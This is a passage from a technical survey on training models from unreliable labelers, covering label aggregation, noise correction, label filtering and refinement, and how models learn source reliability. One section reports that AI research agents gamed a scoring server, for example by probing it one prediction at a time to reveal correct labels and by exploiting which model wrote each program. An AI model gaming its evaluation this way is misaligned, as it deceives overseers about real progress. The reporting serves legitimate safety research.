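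The student can still outperform its labeler, but only with the right number of labels. With at least as many labels as features, it reproduces the labeler exactly. With fewer, many solutions fit the labels, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest weights. This tends to shrink the labeler's weights on features that vary little, and if those weights contain more noise than signal, the student outperforms the labeler. In one simulation with 400 features, the student did better from about 17 labels onward, and the advantage disappeared as the number of labels approached 400. The effect depends on some features varying much more than others, and there is no gain if they all vary equally.

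The labeler's own training data had random noise, but the trained labeler is a fixed function, so its mistakes are predictable from the question. A student can't learn the pattern of mistakes from a few labels, but with enough labels it learns the pattern completely. This agrees with the earlier calculation in bits, where imitating a rule became worthwhile only after a certain number of examples. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025), in which adding more labels from a weaker language model eventually removed most of the student's gain.

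Zeinalpour and Najafi's second setting is closer to a labeler with a blind spot. There is no noise, and all of the labeler's errors come from having too few features to represent the truth. They prove that the student can then outperform its labeler only if it has more features. It also needs the right number of labels. When there are fewer labels than student features, that number must fall within a limited range. When there are more labels than student features, adding labels keeps helping once there are enough of them. So a student with the same number of features as its labeler may correct errors that started as noise, but it needs more features to correct errors caused by what the labeler can't represent. Both results are for linear models.

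### Choosing a labeler by what the student inherits

If a student keeps only the labeler's errors that it can represent, the most accurate labeler may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai analyze this for students that learn the closest function available to them, as the student in the three-feature example does. Such a student's error equals the error it would have had with correct labels plus the part of the labeler's error that it can represent.

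Suppose again that the truth is $2u$ and the student can use only $u$ and $z$. One labeler answers $2u + z$ and has an average squared error of 1. Another answers $2u + 3v$ and has an error of 9. A student trained on the first labeler inherits its whole error, while one trained on the second learns $2u$ exactly because it can't use $v$. The most accurate mix of their labels puts 90% of the weight on the first labeler, but this student would do best with all the weight on the second. Li and Cai prove that weighting labelers by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting for the student, measured by the avoidable part of the student's error.

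In one paper's simulation, the correlation between a labeler's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the labeler's errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. The paper leaves open how often this happens with real labelers.

Whether a student copies systematic errors depends on whether it can represent the rule behind them. It could therefore learn a careful expert's common misconception almost completely, yet filter out the odder mistakes of a much less accurate small model.

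## Can the labeler's errors be modelled and removed?

A developer who knew exactly how a labeler errs could undo the errors before they reached the model. Methods for doing this estimate the errors using other labelers, a trusted set, or what the model already knows. They work well when the chance of an error depends on who gave the label or on the true answer, but much worse when it depends on the kind of question, as with the reviewer's empty-list fault, unless the developer can use one of those sources to identify that kind of question.

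### Estimating error rates from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) starts from patient records that contain errors and for which nobody has the true answers. Its method extends the earlier calculation with three labelers to any number of labelers and classes, and gives each labeler a separate noise matrix. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a software version for crowdsourced labels, describes the procedure. The method can start from the majority vote, then use these guesses about the true answers to estimate each labeler's error rates. It uses those rates to revise the guesses and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

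The revision step uses Bayes's rule. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of questions whose true class is $c$, and $\theta_j(y \mid c)$ the probability that labeler $j$ gives label $y$ when the truth is $c$. Then

$$P(c \mid y_1, \dots, y_J) \;\propto\; \pi_c \prod_{j=1}^{J} \theta_j(y_j \mid c).$$

Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example that translates easily into code review. Suppose 20% of snippets are faulty. One reviewer rejects 75% of faulty snippets and 40% of good ones, another rejects 65% and 30%, and a third rejects 90% and 20%. The first two reject a snippet and the third approves it. Multiplying the base rate by the probability of each verdict gives $0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 = 0.00975$ for a faulty snippet and $0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.0768$ for a good one. The snippet has an 11% chance of being faulty, although two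 of the three reviewers rejected it.

The formula multiplies the probabilities together, which is valid only if the labelers' errors are independent once the true class is fixed. Suppose 400 of 1,000 snippets are faulty. Reviewer A misses the 100 empty-list faults, and so does a colleague. Reviewer B catches those faults but misses 60 time-zone faults. Nobody makes any other mistakes, so A and the colleague give identical labels on every snippet.

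The Dawid-Skene model draws the wrong conclusion from these labels. It estimates that A and the colleague never err, and that B misses 20% of faults and rejects one good snippet in seven. These estimates reproduce the frequency of every combination of labels exactly, so collecting more labels would only confirm them. They put B's accuracy at 84% and A's at 100%, when the true figures are 94% and 90%. The true error rates fit the data worse because the model cannot represent two reviewers making the same mistake on the same snippet.

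*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case with three judges in which a method that assumes the judges err independently chooses the wrong label with near-certainty, even though it has each judge's correct error rates. The paper also proves that in some settings where every judge is better than chance, such a method keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges vote. Its alternative adds a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote together, and it beat the classical methods on three real datasets.

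Shared errors also limit the classical methods in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the truth. On one set of 1,000 questions, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges on any of four datasets, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli chose a third of the questions from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But all nine models were also wrong together on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

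### Correcting the loss with trusted examples

A trusted set lets the developer measure the errors directly. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the gold loss correction in 2018. This method first trains a network on the untrusted labels, so that it learns to predict what the labeler would say. The developer then runs the network on the trusted examples and averages its predictions for each true class. Each average is one row of the estimated noise matrix.

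Suppose there are four trusted snippets that are really faulty, and the network gives the label "faulty" probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%. The average is 70%. On four trusted snippets that are really good, it gives 20%, 10%, 10% and 0%, an average of 10%. The estimated matrix, with "faulty" first, is

$$\hat C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A second network then learns the truth. Let $s$ be its probability that a snippet is really faulty. Before comparing this with the reviewer's label, training converts it into the probability that the reviewer would record "faulty":

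$$0.7\,s + 0.1\,(1 - s) = 0.1 + 0.6\,s.$$

If the reviewer records "faulty" for 43% of snippets of some kind, ordinary training pushes the network toward a 43% probability of "faulty", so its top answer is "correct". With the conversion, the best fit is $0.1 + 0.6s = 0.43$, so $s = 55\%$ and the top answer is "faulty". The developer also trains the second network on the trusted examples without the conversion. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses $s$.

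Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with several kinds of wrong label. The table gives error rates when 5% of the labels are trusted. The rates in the first two rows are roughly averages over levels of corruption from none to complete.

| Source of wrong labels | Trusted labels only | All labels, uncorrected | All labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
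| Random class | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.0% |
| One particular wrong class for each true class | 39.6% | 53.3% | 6.6% |
| A weak classifier | 39.6% | 27.1% | 21.9% |

In the second row, the method corrects severe systematic error almost completely. At the highest level of corruption every label is wrong, but the errors depend only on the true class, so a matrix describes them exactly. The weak classifier experiment is closer to weak-to-strong training. Hendrycks and colleagues sampled labels from the predictions of the same kind of network with less training. Its mistakes depend on the particular image, so a single matrix captures them only on average, and the correction recovers much less.

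The correction does not help with the empty-list fault. The reviewer catches 300 of the 400 faulty snippets, so the estimated chance of rejecting a faulty one is 75%, and the conversion turns $s$ into $0.75s$. The reviewer never rejects empty-list snippets, so the best fit for them is still $s = 0$. The correction also introduces errors elsewhere. If an ordinary snippet has a 40% chance of a fault the reviewer always catches, snippets like it get the label "faulty" 40% of the time. The correction raises this to $0.4 / 0.75 = 53\%$, which wrongly makes "faulty" the more likely answer. A separate matrix for each kind of snippet would avoid both problems, but the developer would have to know which kinds matter and have trusted examples of each.

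*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that, with a panel of language-model judges, a limited number of trusted labels is usually more useful for adjusting the full panel's predictions than for choosing its most accurate members.

### Learning how much to trust each annotator

Dawid-Skene needs several labels for each question, while many datasets have only one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get around this by estimating the annotators' reliability while they train the model. Suppose an annotator labels a question that has $K$ possible answers. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, and let $e$ be the annotator's expertise, a number between 0 and 1. REALM assumes that the annotator records $y$ with probability

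$$e\,p_y + (1 - e)\,\frac{1}{K}.$$

An annotator with $e = 0$ guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and all the expertise values together, using only the labels and the identity of each annotator.

The effect is to weaken the influence of unreliable annotators. Compared with ordinary training, a label $y$ pulls the model toward itself with a strength of

$$\frac{e\,p_y}{e\,p_y + (1-e)/K}.$$

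If there are four options and the model assigns the recorded one a probability of 5%, the strength is 64% for an annotator with expertise 0.9 and about 2% for one with expertise 0.1. An annotator's expertise rises when the model assigns their label a probability above $1/K$ and falls when it is below, so annotators gain influence by agreeing with the model.

Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 models with up to 780 million weights on labels from real crowd workers. To train models to spot personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, they used the 150 workers who agreed least with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed most. With one label per comment, the 250-million-weight model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary training. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, Dawid-Skene followed by training 91.6%, and majority voting 84.9%. REALM beat every alternative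 on the three datasets with such mixed pools of workers. Workers who weren't selected this way would vary less in quality, and on a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

They also simulated systematic errors, using three annotators who were right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time. When an annotator erred, they moved the answer down the list of options by a fixed number of places, which differed for each annotator. On the three datasets with four or five options, REALM improved the largest model by 2.5, 7.7 and 10.5 points, compared with 3.9, 8.3 and 10.1 for random errors. With two or three options, one annotator's shift leads back to the right answer, so those results are hard to interpret.

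These errors were predictable, but no two annotators made the same ones. With five options, the right answer made up about 37% of the labels, and the two most common wrong answers made up 30% each. If the two poor annotators had used the same shift, their shared wrong answer would have made up 60% of the labels. REALM could then have treated those two annotators as the experts, much as Dawid-Skene does with A and the colleague.

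REALM also gives each annotator a single expertise value for all questions, which Ghiasvand and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose the reviewer's value is 0.9 and the model starts by giving "correct" a probability of only 10% on empty-list snippets. Each wrong label then has 64% of the effect it would have in ordinary training, rising to 90% once the model's probability reaches one half. The model therefore learns the error a little more slowly than in ordinary training, but it ends up with the same wrong answer. An expertise value that varies with the question might prevent this, but Ghiasvand and colleagues leave that for later work.

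### Predicting which labels are right

When the labeler is a model, its internal activity may contain signs that a label is wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to detect these signs. The labeler, a weak model, answers questions with known answers, and the network learns to predict from the labeler's last-layer activity whether each answer is right. The developer then uses the network to score the labeler's answers to new questions and trains the student on the highest-scoring ones.

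The results below compare this with training on the same number of weak labels for randomly chosen questions, and with training on correct labels. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task and models | Weak model | Student before training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
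| Competition math, Qwen3 1.7B to 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Filtering recovered nearly all of the benefit of correct labels in the first two rows and did better than correct labels in the third. The third result has more to do with the choice of puzzles than with the labels. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the dataset's correct ones, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The filter had favored easier puzzles, although difficulty alone didn't explain the gain for the larger students. The approach can also be repeated, with each student labeling for a larger one, which raised the 14B model's chess score to 48.2%.

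The method assumes that the weak model's internal activity differs between right and wrong answers, and that the difference looks the same on new questions. This held when the new questions came from a different dataset in the same format, such as another multiple-choice test, but held less well when the format changed. A weak model that is mistaken about empty lists may process those snippets the same way as ones it gets right, so the filter would have nothing to detect. The network takes activations as input, so the developer can't apply it directly to a human labeler.

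Even a perfect filter would not rule out an evaluation simulator, because the second theorem applies to flawless training labels too.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues offer a way to choose how strict the filter should be, using a small trusted set from the new questions. If $n$ trusted examples score above a threshold and a share $\hat r$ of them have wrong labels, the true share of wrong labels above that threshold is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

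$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 200$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the second term is 8.7 points, so the observed share of wrong labels must be about 1.3% or lower to guarantee that at most 10% are wrong. In their example, a 10% limit kept 16.1% of the weak labels. The bound covers only the total error rate, so the remaining errors could all be of one kind.

### Rewriting the training data

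Fine-tuning often uses written demonstrations, such as worked solutions, followed by people's comparisons between pairs of model responses. Ye and colleagues studied how to use the comparisons when both kinds of data are unreliable. The usual method is RLHF, and they used a common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model and penalizes it for moving too far from its starting point.

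With comparisons from a small model, DPO brought little or no improvement. A weak penalty let the model learn to exploit the errors in the comparisons, while a strong one kept it from moving far enough to unlearn the errors it had picked up from the demonstrations. With perfect comparisons, a weak penalty worked well, so the unreliable comparisons caused the dilemma.

Ye and colleagues proposed using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement, has five steps:

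1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each half.
3. Have each copy write new responses to the prompts in the half it did not train on.
4. Ask the unreliable labeler to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstration where the labeler prefers the new response, changing at most 15% of the dataset per round and starting with the choices the labeler is most confident about.

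After each round, a fresh copy of the base model trains on the revised dataset, so it doesn't inherit the previous model's errors. The method did better than DPO in all four tests that used small models as labelers. These tests covered math, database queries and safe instruction-following. Performance fell when the researchers accepted new responses without the comparisons.

They then repeated the comparison of refinement and DPO using human workers. Workers spent one or two minutes writing each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 to 60 seconds comparing each pair of responses. When asked to explain random forests, a machine-learning method, one worker described a forest missing from maps. Another worker later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. In both rounds, workers preferred the model's response with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time. Refinement again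 beat DPO, though the evidence covers only two rounds.

The method assumes that the labeler can recognize a better response more often than not. Suppose 60% of demonstrations and 65% of new responses are right, independently of each other. Both are right on 39% of prompts, and exactly one is right on 47%. If the labeler picks the right one 70% of the time and the developer accepts every choice, the dataset's accuracy rises to $39 + 0.7 \times 47 \approx 72\%$. If the labeler picks the right one only 30% of the time, accuracy falls to 53%. This would happen with a reviewer who sees the extra code for handling an empty list as clutter.

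Splitting the data does not help with such errors either. It prevents a model from repeating mistakes it memorized for particular prompts, but a systematic mistake appears in both halves, so a model that learns it from one half will repeat it on the other.

### Nine AI agents look for a better method

People designed each of the methods so far around a particular idea about the errors. In the automated weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues instead had AI agents search for methods. The weak labeler was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion weights, and the student was the base model Qwen3-4B. The three tasks were to judge which of two chat responses is better, whether a solution to a math problem is right, and whether a program is right. Each task had some test questions like the training ones and others that were harder or came from a different source.

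Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for a combined 800 hours over five days, which cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, a shared forum and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions it submitted. The agents could not see any correct labels. They reached a PGR of 0.97.

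In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human baseline.

### The noisy-channel method

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, builds directly on Dawid-Skene. It treats the weak labeler as a noisy channel, a process that takes in the true answer and sometimes outputs the wrong one.

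The method uses a prior, which is an initial estimate of the answer made without the labels. To get it, the method asks the untrained student each question in several wordings, with the options in both orders, and records how strongly the student favors each answer. The method also uses a channel, which gives the weak labeler's error rates. These rates vary by question, unlike those in a single noise matrix, and depend on the labeler's confidence, on how strongly and consistently the student favors an answer, and on whether the student and labeler agree. The method fits the rates without using any correct answers, by finding those that make the observed labels most probable.

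Bayes's rule then combines the two into a posterior, a revised probability for each answer. Suppose the student gives a program a 70% chance of being faulty and the labeler approves it. If the channel estimates that the labeler approves 30% of faulty programs like this one and 90% of good ones, the probability of a fault becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = 44\%.$$

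If the channel estimates that the labeler approves 80% of faulty programs of this kind, the label is weak evidence and the probability is 67%, close to the prior. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the original labels. The method then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the channel, recalculates the posterior, and repeats the cycle once more.

The channel can correct a blind spot that a single matrix can't. If the student recognizes empty-list faults, the channel can learn that the labeler's approval is weak evidence of correctness where the student is confident of a fault.

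### Whether the agents' methods carry over

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' chat methods on the other tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, where it about doubled the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much less accurate on code.

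They also tried the noisy-channel method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and data showing which chat responses people preferred. (The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the research post identifies it as the one that had scored 0.78.) The score on held-out data rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the prior, because the base model had only weak preferences between the production responses. When the prior is close to 50%, the posterior follows the label, so the method can correct almost nothing. They had asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first would draw out stronger preferences.

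The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On math, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the labeler. On code, agents ran the programs against tests and worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right. Some kept whichever of many random training runs happened to score best and used it to train the next model. Others changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which reveals the correct label when there are only two options. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

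The 0.97 should still be discounted somewhat because the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the chat test questions in effect became a tuning set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. The results on math and code are better evidence, and they show real but uneven progress. PGR also compares the student with a copy trained on correct labels, so questions that both the labeler and that copy get wrong do not count against a method.

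### When the labeler and the model make the same mistake

The noisy-channel method uses the student's opinion to catch the labeler's errors, which requires the student to be right where the labeler is wrong. Suppose the base model shares the reviewer's blind spot and gives an empty-list snippet only a 10% chance of being faulty. The reviewer approves it, and the channel's error rates are 30% and 90% as before. The probability of a fault becomes

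$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = 3.6\%.$$

The student gave the wrong answer a probability of 90% before the label was included, and it then trains on a target that raises this to 96%. The Bayesian update counts one shared mistake as two independent pieces of evidence, as Dawid-Skene did with the two reviewers. Repeating the cycle increases the error, because the student's new prediction becomes the next prior and its agreement with the labeler makes the labeler look reliable.

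Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, would have the same problem. It uses contrast-consistent search to find, without labels, a direction in the student's activity that separates true from false. It then gives more weight to training examples where the classification from this direction agrees with the weak label. REALM assigns higher expertise to annotators who agree with the model. In label refinement, both the proposed response and the existing one would contain the shared fault, so the labeler could not choose a correct one.

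Goel and colleagues found experimentally that the student gains more when it and its labeler are less alike. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in theory for labelers that have learned a misleading pattern.

Mistakes that the model shares with the labeler are all among the questions where the two agree, so a developer checking labels by hand won't find them by looking at disagreements, the natural place to start. If 5% of the agreed answers are wrong, a random check of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If the shared mistake affects one agreed answer in 1,000, the developer needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance of finding it.

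## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

The methods in the previous section weigh labelers for the model. A model could also learn how reliable each source is and use this whenever it reads a claim. Experiments show that small models can be trained to do this. In tests from 2026, however, larger models often used information about reliability badly. A model that has learned which source is best may also just repeat what that source would say.

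### One claim, two sources

Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true before anyone comments on it. A low-trust source asserts claims like this 90% of the time when they are true and 60% of the time when they are false. The chance that it asserts this one is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.69.$$

A model that imitates the source asserts the claim with probability 0.69. A truth-tracking model treats the assertion as evidence, and by Bayes's rule the claim's probability becomes

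$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.69} \approx 0.39.$$

So the source will probably assert the claim, and the claim is still probably false after it does.

Now a better source asserts the claim too. It asserts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the low-trust source's. The calculation is easier in odds, where each assertion multiplies the odds by the source's likelihood ratio, the chance that it asserts a true claim divided by the chance that it asserts a false one. The low-trust source's ratio is $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ and the better source's is $0.8/0.1 = 8$, so

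$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 1.5 \times 8 \approx 5.1,$$

which is a probability of 0.84.

The likelihood ratio is a precise measure of trust. One assertion from the better source is slightly stronger evidence than five independent assertions from sources like the low-trust one, since $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$. If the better source had only copied the other, the probability would have stayed at 0.39. The code reviewer's approval has a ratio of 1 as evidence that a snippet handles empty lists properly, because the reviewer approves the snippet whether or not it does.

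A source's silence is also evidence. If the low-trust source doesn't assert the claim, the claim's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10, a larger change than if the source had asserted it.

### What predicting text rewards

Nobody gives a language model the figures 90% and 60%, but its training text contains many sources commenting on the same claims. The better source asserts a claim 37% of the time when the low-trust source has asserted it, and 17% of the time when the low-trust source has been silent. A model that ignored the low-trust source would predict 31% every time, and its average loss would be about 0.03 bits per claim higher than that of a model that used it.

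A model could learn this as a correlation if there were only two sources, but with thousands, storing a separate rule for every pair would take far more space than storing how reliable each source is and using that to estimate whether a claim is true. Ordinary training on text could therefore push a model toward something like Bayes's rule.

Small networks can learn how much to trust a source when the task is simple enough. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained transformers from scratch to predict numbers from a few examples. Sometimes the networks also got a description of the underlying rule, but these descriptions were not always correct. When the descriptions were as reliable in testing as in training, the networks relied on them almost as much as an ideal Bayesian predictor would. In the worst case, a description was worth about 14 examples to the network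 and 16 to the ideal predictor. When the reliability changed, the networks kept trusting descriptions as much as before, because a description gives no sign of how reliable it is.

### Truthful personas

A model that has learned which sources are reliable on some topics might apply that knowledge to topics where it has less evidence. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn to separate truth from falsehood this way. Writers who tend to be truthful may share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these writers into a "truthful persona", infer from the context whether the writer fits it and, if so, continue the text truthfully.

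Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using Lin and colleagues' questions about common misconceptions. A probe given only the model's activity while it read a question could predict whether the coming answer would be truthful. The probe scored about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall, which was better than chance but far from reliable.

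They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10%. Training on a fifth of the set had the same effect as training on all of it, as one would expect if training selects a persona the model already has. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help.

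Some of the gain may come from the model learning to answer "no". Joshi and colleagues point out that this is often the right answer, because many of these questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, but false training lowered it to 31%.

In their other experiment, which controlled the training text completely, small transformers learned arithmetic from equations by several "agents", each marked by a symbol. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, and each agent mostly used one of the two for each operator. In one version, some agents were truthful on all operators and others on none. The models then gave true answers for truthful agents and false answers for untruthful ones on operators they had never seen those agents use.

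In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. The model gave a false answer on the unseen operator for the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in training had been wrong about that operator. This is closer to the code reviewer problem, where a model would trust the reviewer on empty lists because of a good record on other faults. Joshi and colleagues also do not expect truthfulness to generalize to contexts where the training data contain no truthful statements.

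### When truth is worth inferring

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that a model can learn to represent truth without any clues from style. They assumed only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones.

Their toy data consist of pairs of statements, each linking a subject to an attribute, such as "the capital of France" to "Paris". With probability $\rho$ both attributes in a pair are correct, and otherwise both are random. Once a model has memorized the correct attributes, it can check whether the first statement is true and use the result to predict the second.

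Let $n$ be the number of possible attributes, which is very large. A model that knows whether the pair is truthful has a penalty of 0 bits on the second attribute of a true pair and $\log_2 n$ bits on that of a false one. A model that doesn't know has to divide its probability, and its penalties are $-\log_2 \rho$ and $\log_2 n - \log_2(1-\rho)$. Averaging over both kinds of pair, knowing saves

$$-\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho) \text{ bits.}$$

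The saving is 1 bit when half of the pairs are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The same formula gave the imitator's advantage on systematic errors, because in both cases the saving comes from predicting when an error will occur. Here, predicting errors requires a representation of truth.

Single-layer transformers learned to distinguish true statements from false ones, but only after memorizing the facts. When 99% of the subject-attribute pairs were true, the models memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and they then confidently predicted the correct second attribute even after a false statement. Only after about 7,500 batches could a linear probe separate true pairs from false ones, and at about the same time the models became less confident after a false statement. The network adds the vectors for a subject and its attribute, which partly cancel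 if the attribute matches the one in memory. The next step rescales every vector to a standard length. When the vectors have partly cancelled, this amplifies what is left, including the prediction for the next attribute, so the network is more confident after true statements.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in natural text is thinner. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would also be marked this way, so this doesn't show that writers' errors cluster.

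The predicted behavior occurs in a real model. Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, gave the right answer to a simple factual question about 4.6 times as much probability after true statements as after two false ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, the right answer became more likely again.

In this result, the model had learned the fact and detected that the context was unreliable, but it used this information to predict more unreliable text. Estimating a speaker's reliability accurately makes a model better at imitating that speaker. It leads to true answers only if something else, such as fine-tuning or a prompt, makes the model answer as a reliable speaker would.

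In the toy model, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. If most reviewers in the training text approve code that mishandles empty lists, the same mechanism would mark their verdict as true.

### Learning more from reliable-looking text

If a model can recognize reliable sources, training might also make it absorb more of what they say. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using source tags that had no prior meaning. They fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Separate training documents defined aliases, for example by stating that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two source tags, both random six-character strings.

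In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the question-and-answer pairs. If "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with the pairs. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions, some with each tag, for new aliases and people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new aliases and counted how often its answers fit the definitions.

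The model's answers agreed more often with definitions that had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, since the penalty on the definitions was essentially the same for both tags. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text, so the paper calls the effect implicit meta-learning and describes it as small but significant. The gap was larger when the model was asked directly for the name behind an alias.

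They also varied the conditions:

- **Reliability of the tags.** The effect grew as the tags became better guides in the first stage and vanished when they carried no information. When the tags were right for 95% of people, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones.
- **Model size.** The effect first became noticeable at about 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger Pythia models. It also appeared in Llama 2 and, weakly, in a tiny network trained from scratch.
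- **Batch size.** The effect weakened as each training step averaged over more examples, and it all but disappeared when a step covered nearly the whole dataset. The models' general performance fell too, so it is unclear how much of this is specific to trust.

One possible cause is that, after the first stage, learning a reliably tagged definition pushes the weights in much the same direction as learning the related answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these directions and found that they were more similar for the reliable tag, but they say they have no conclusive explanation. It is also unclear why, on the direct test, a tag the model had never seen did better than the reliable one. Perhaps the model had learned to distrust the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one.

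*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test on the largest GPT-3 model, with two invented news sources that described the same chatbots differently. Other training examples agreed with one source more often than with the other. When one source was right 100%, 90% or 75% of the time, GPT-3 repeated that source's description of new chatbots in 98%, 100% and 92% of cases, respectively. In the 75% case, a model that matched frequencies would have repeated the description only 75% of the time, so GPT-3 came close to the best strategy for guessing, which is to follow the more reliable source every time.

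For a developer, this suggests marking the trusted set with its own tag and hoping that the model learns more from whatever carries that tag later. Scientist AI, a proposal for models that judge claims, also uses explicit markings. But tags carry a risk. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned models on data in which an annotation marked the correct option with varying reliability. Models followed the annotation more as it became more reliable, and their accuracy on grade-school math fell from 81–87%, when the annotation was right half the time, to 32–41%, even though every training label was correct. Following the annotation was apparently easier to learn than solving the problems, and anyone who can write such an annotation can then steer the model.

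### Acting on stated reliability

Current assistants often read text from sources of known quality, and several 2026 studies tested how much that quality affects their answers. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers. Each model answered a question, was told that a named news site gave a different figure, and then answered again. Across about 670,000 trials, how far a model changed its answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability rating and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were better at telling good claims from bad ones but no better at distinguishing sources.

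The models' limited knowledge of which sites are reliable explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate the sites, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real ones. But the models also adjusted their answers much less consistently than their own ratings warranted (a correlation of 0.46). The test paired claims and sites at random, so heeding the better sites would not have improved accuracy, which made it easy to ignore the source.

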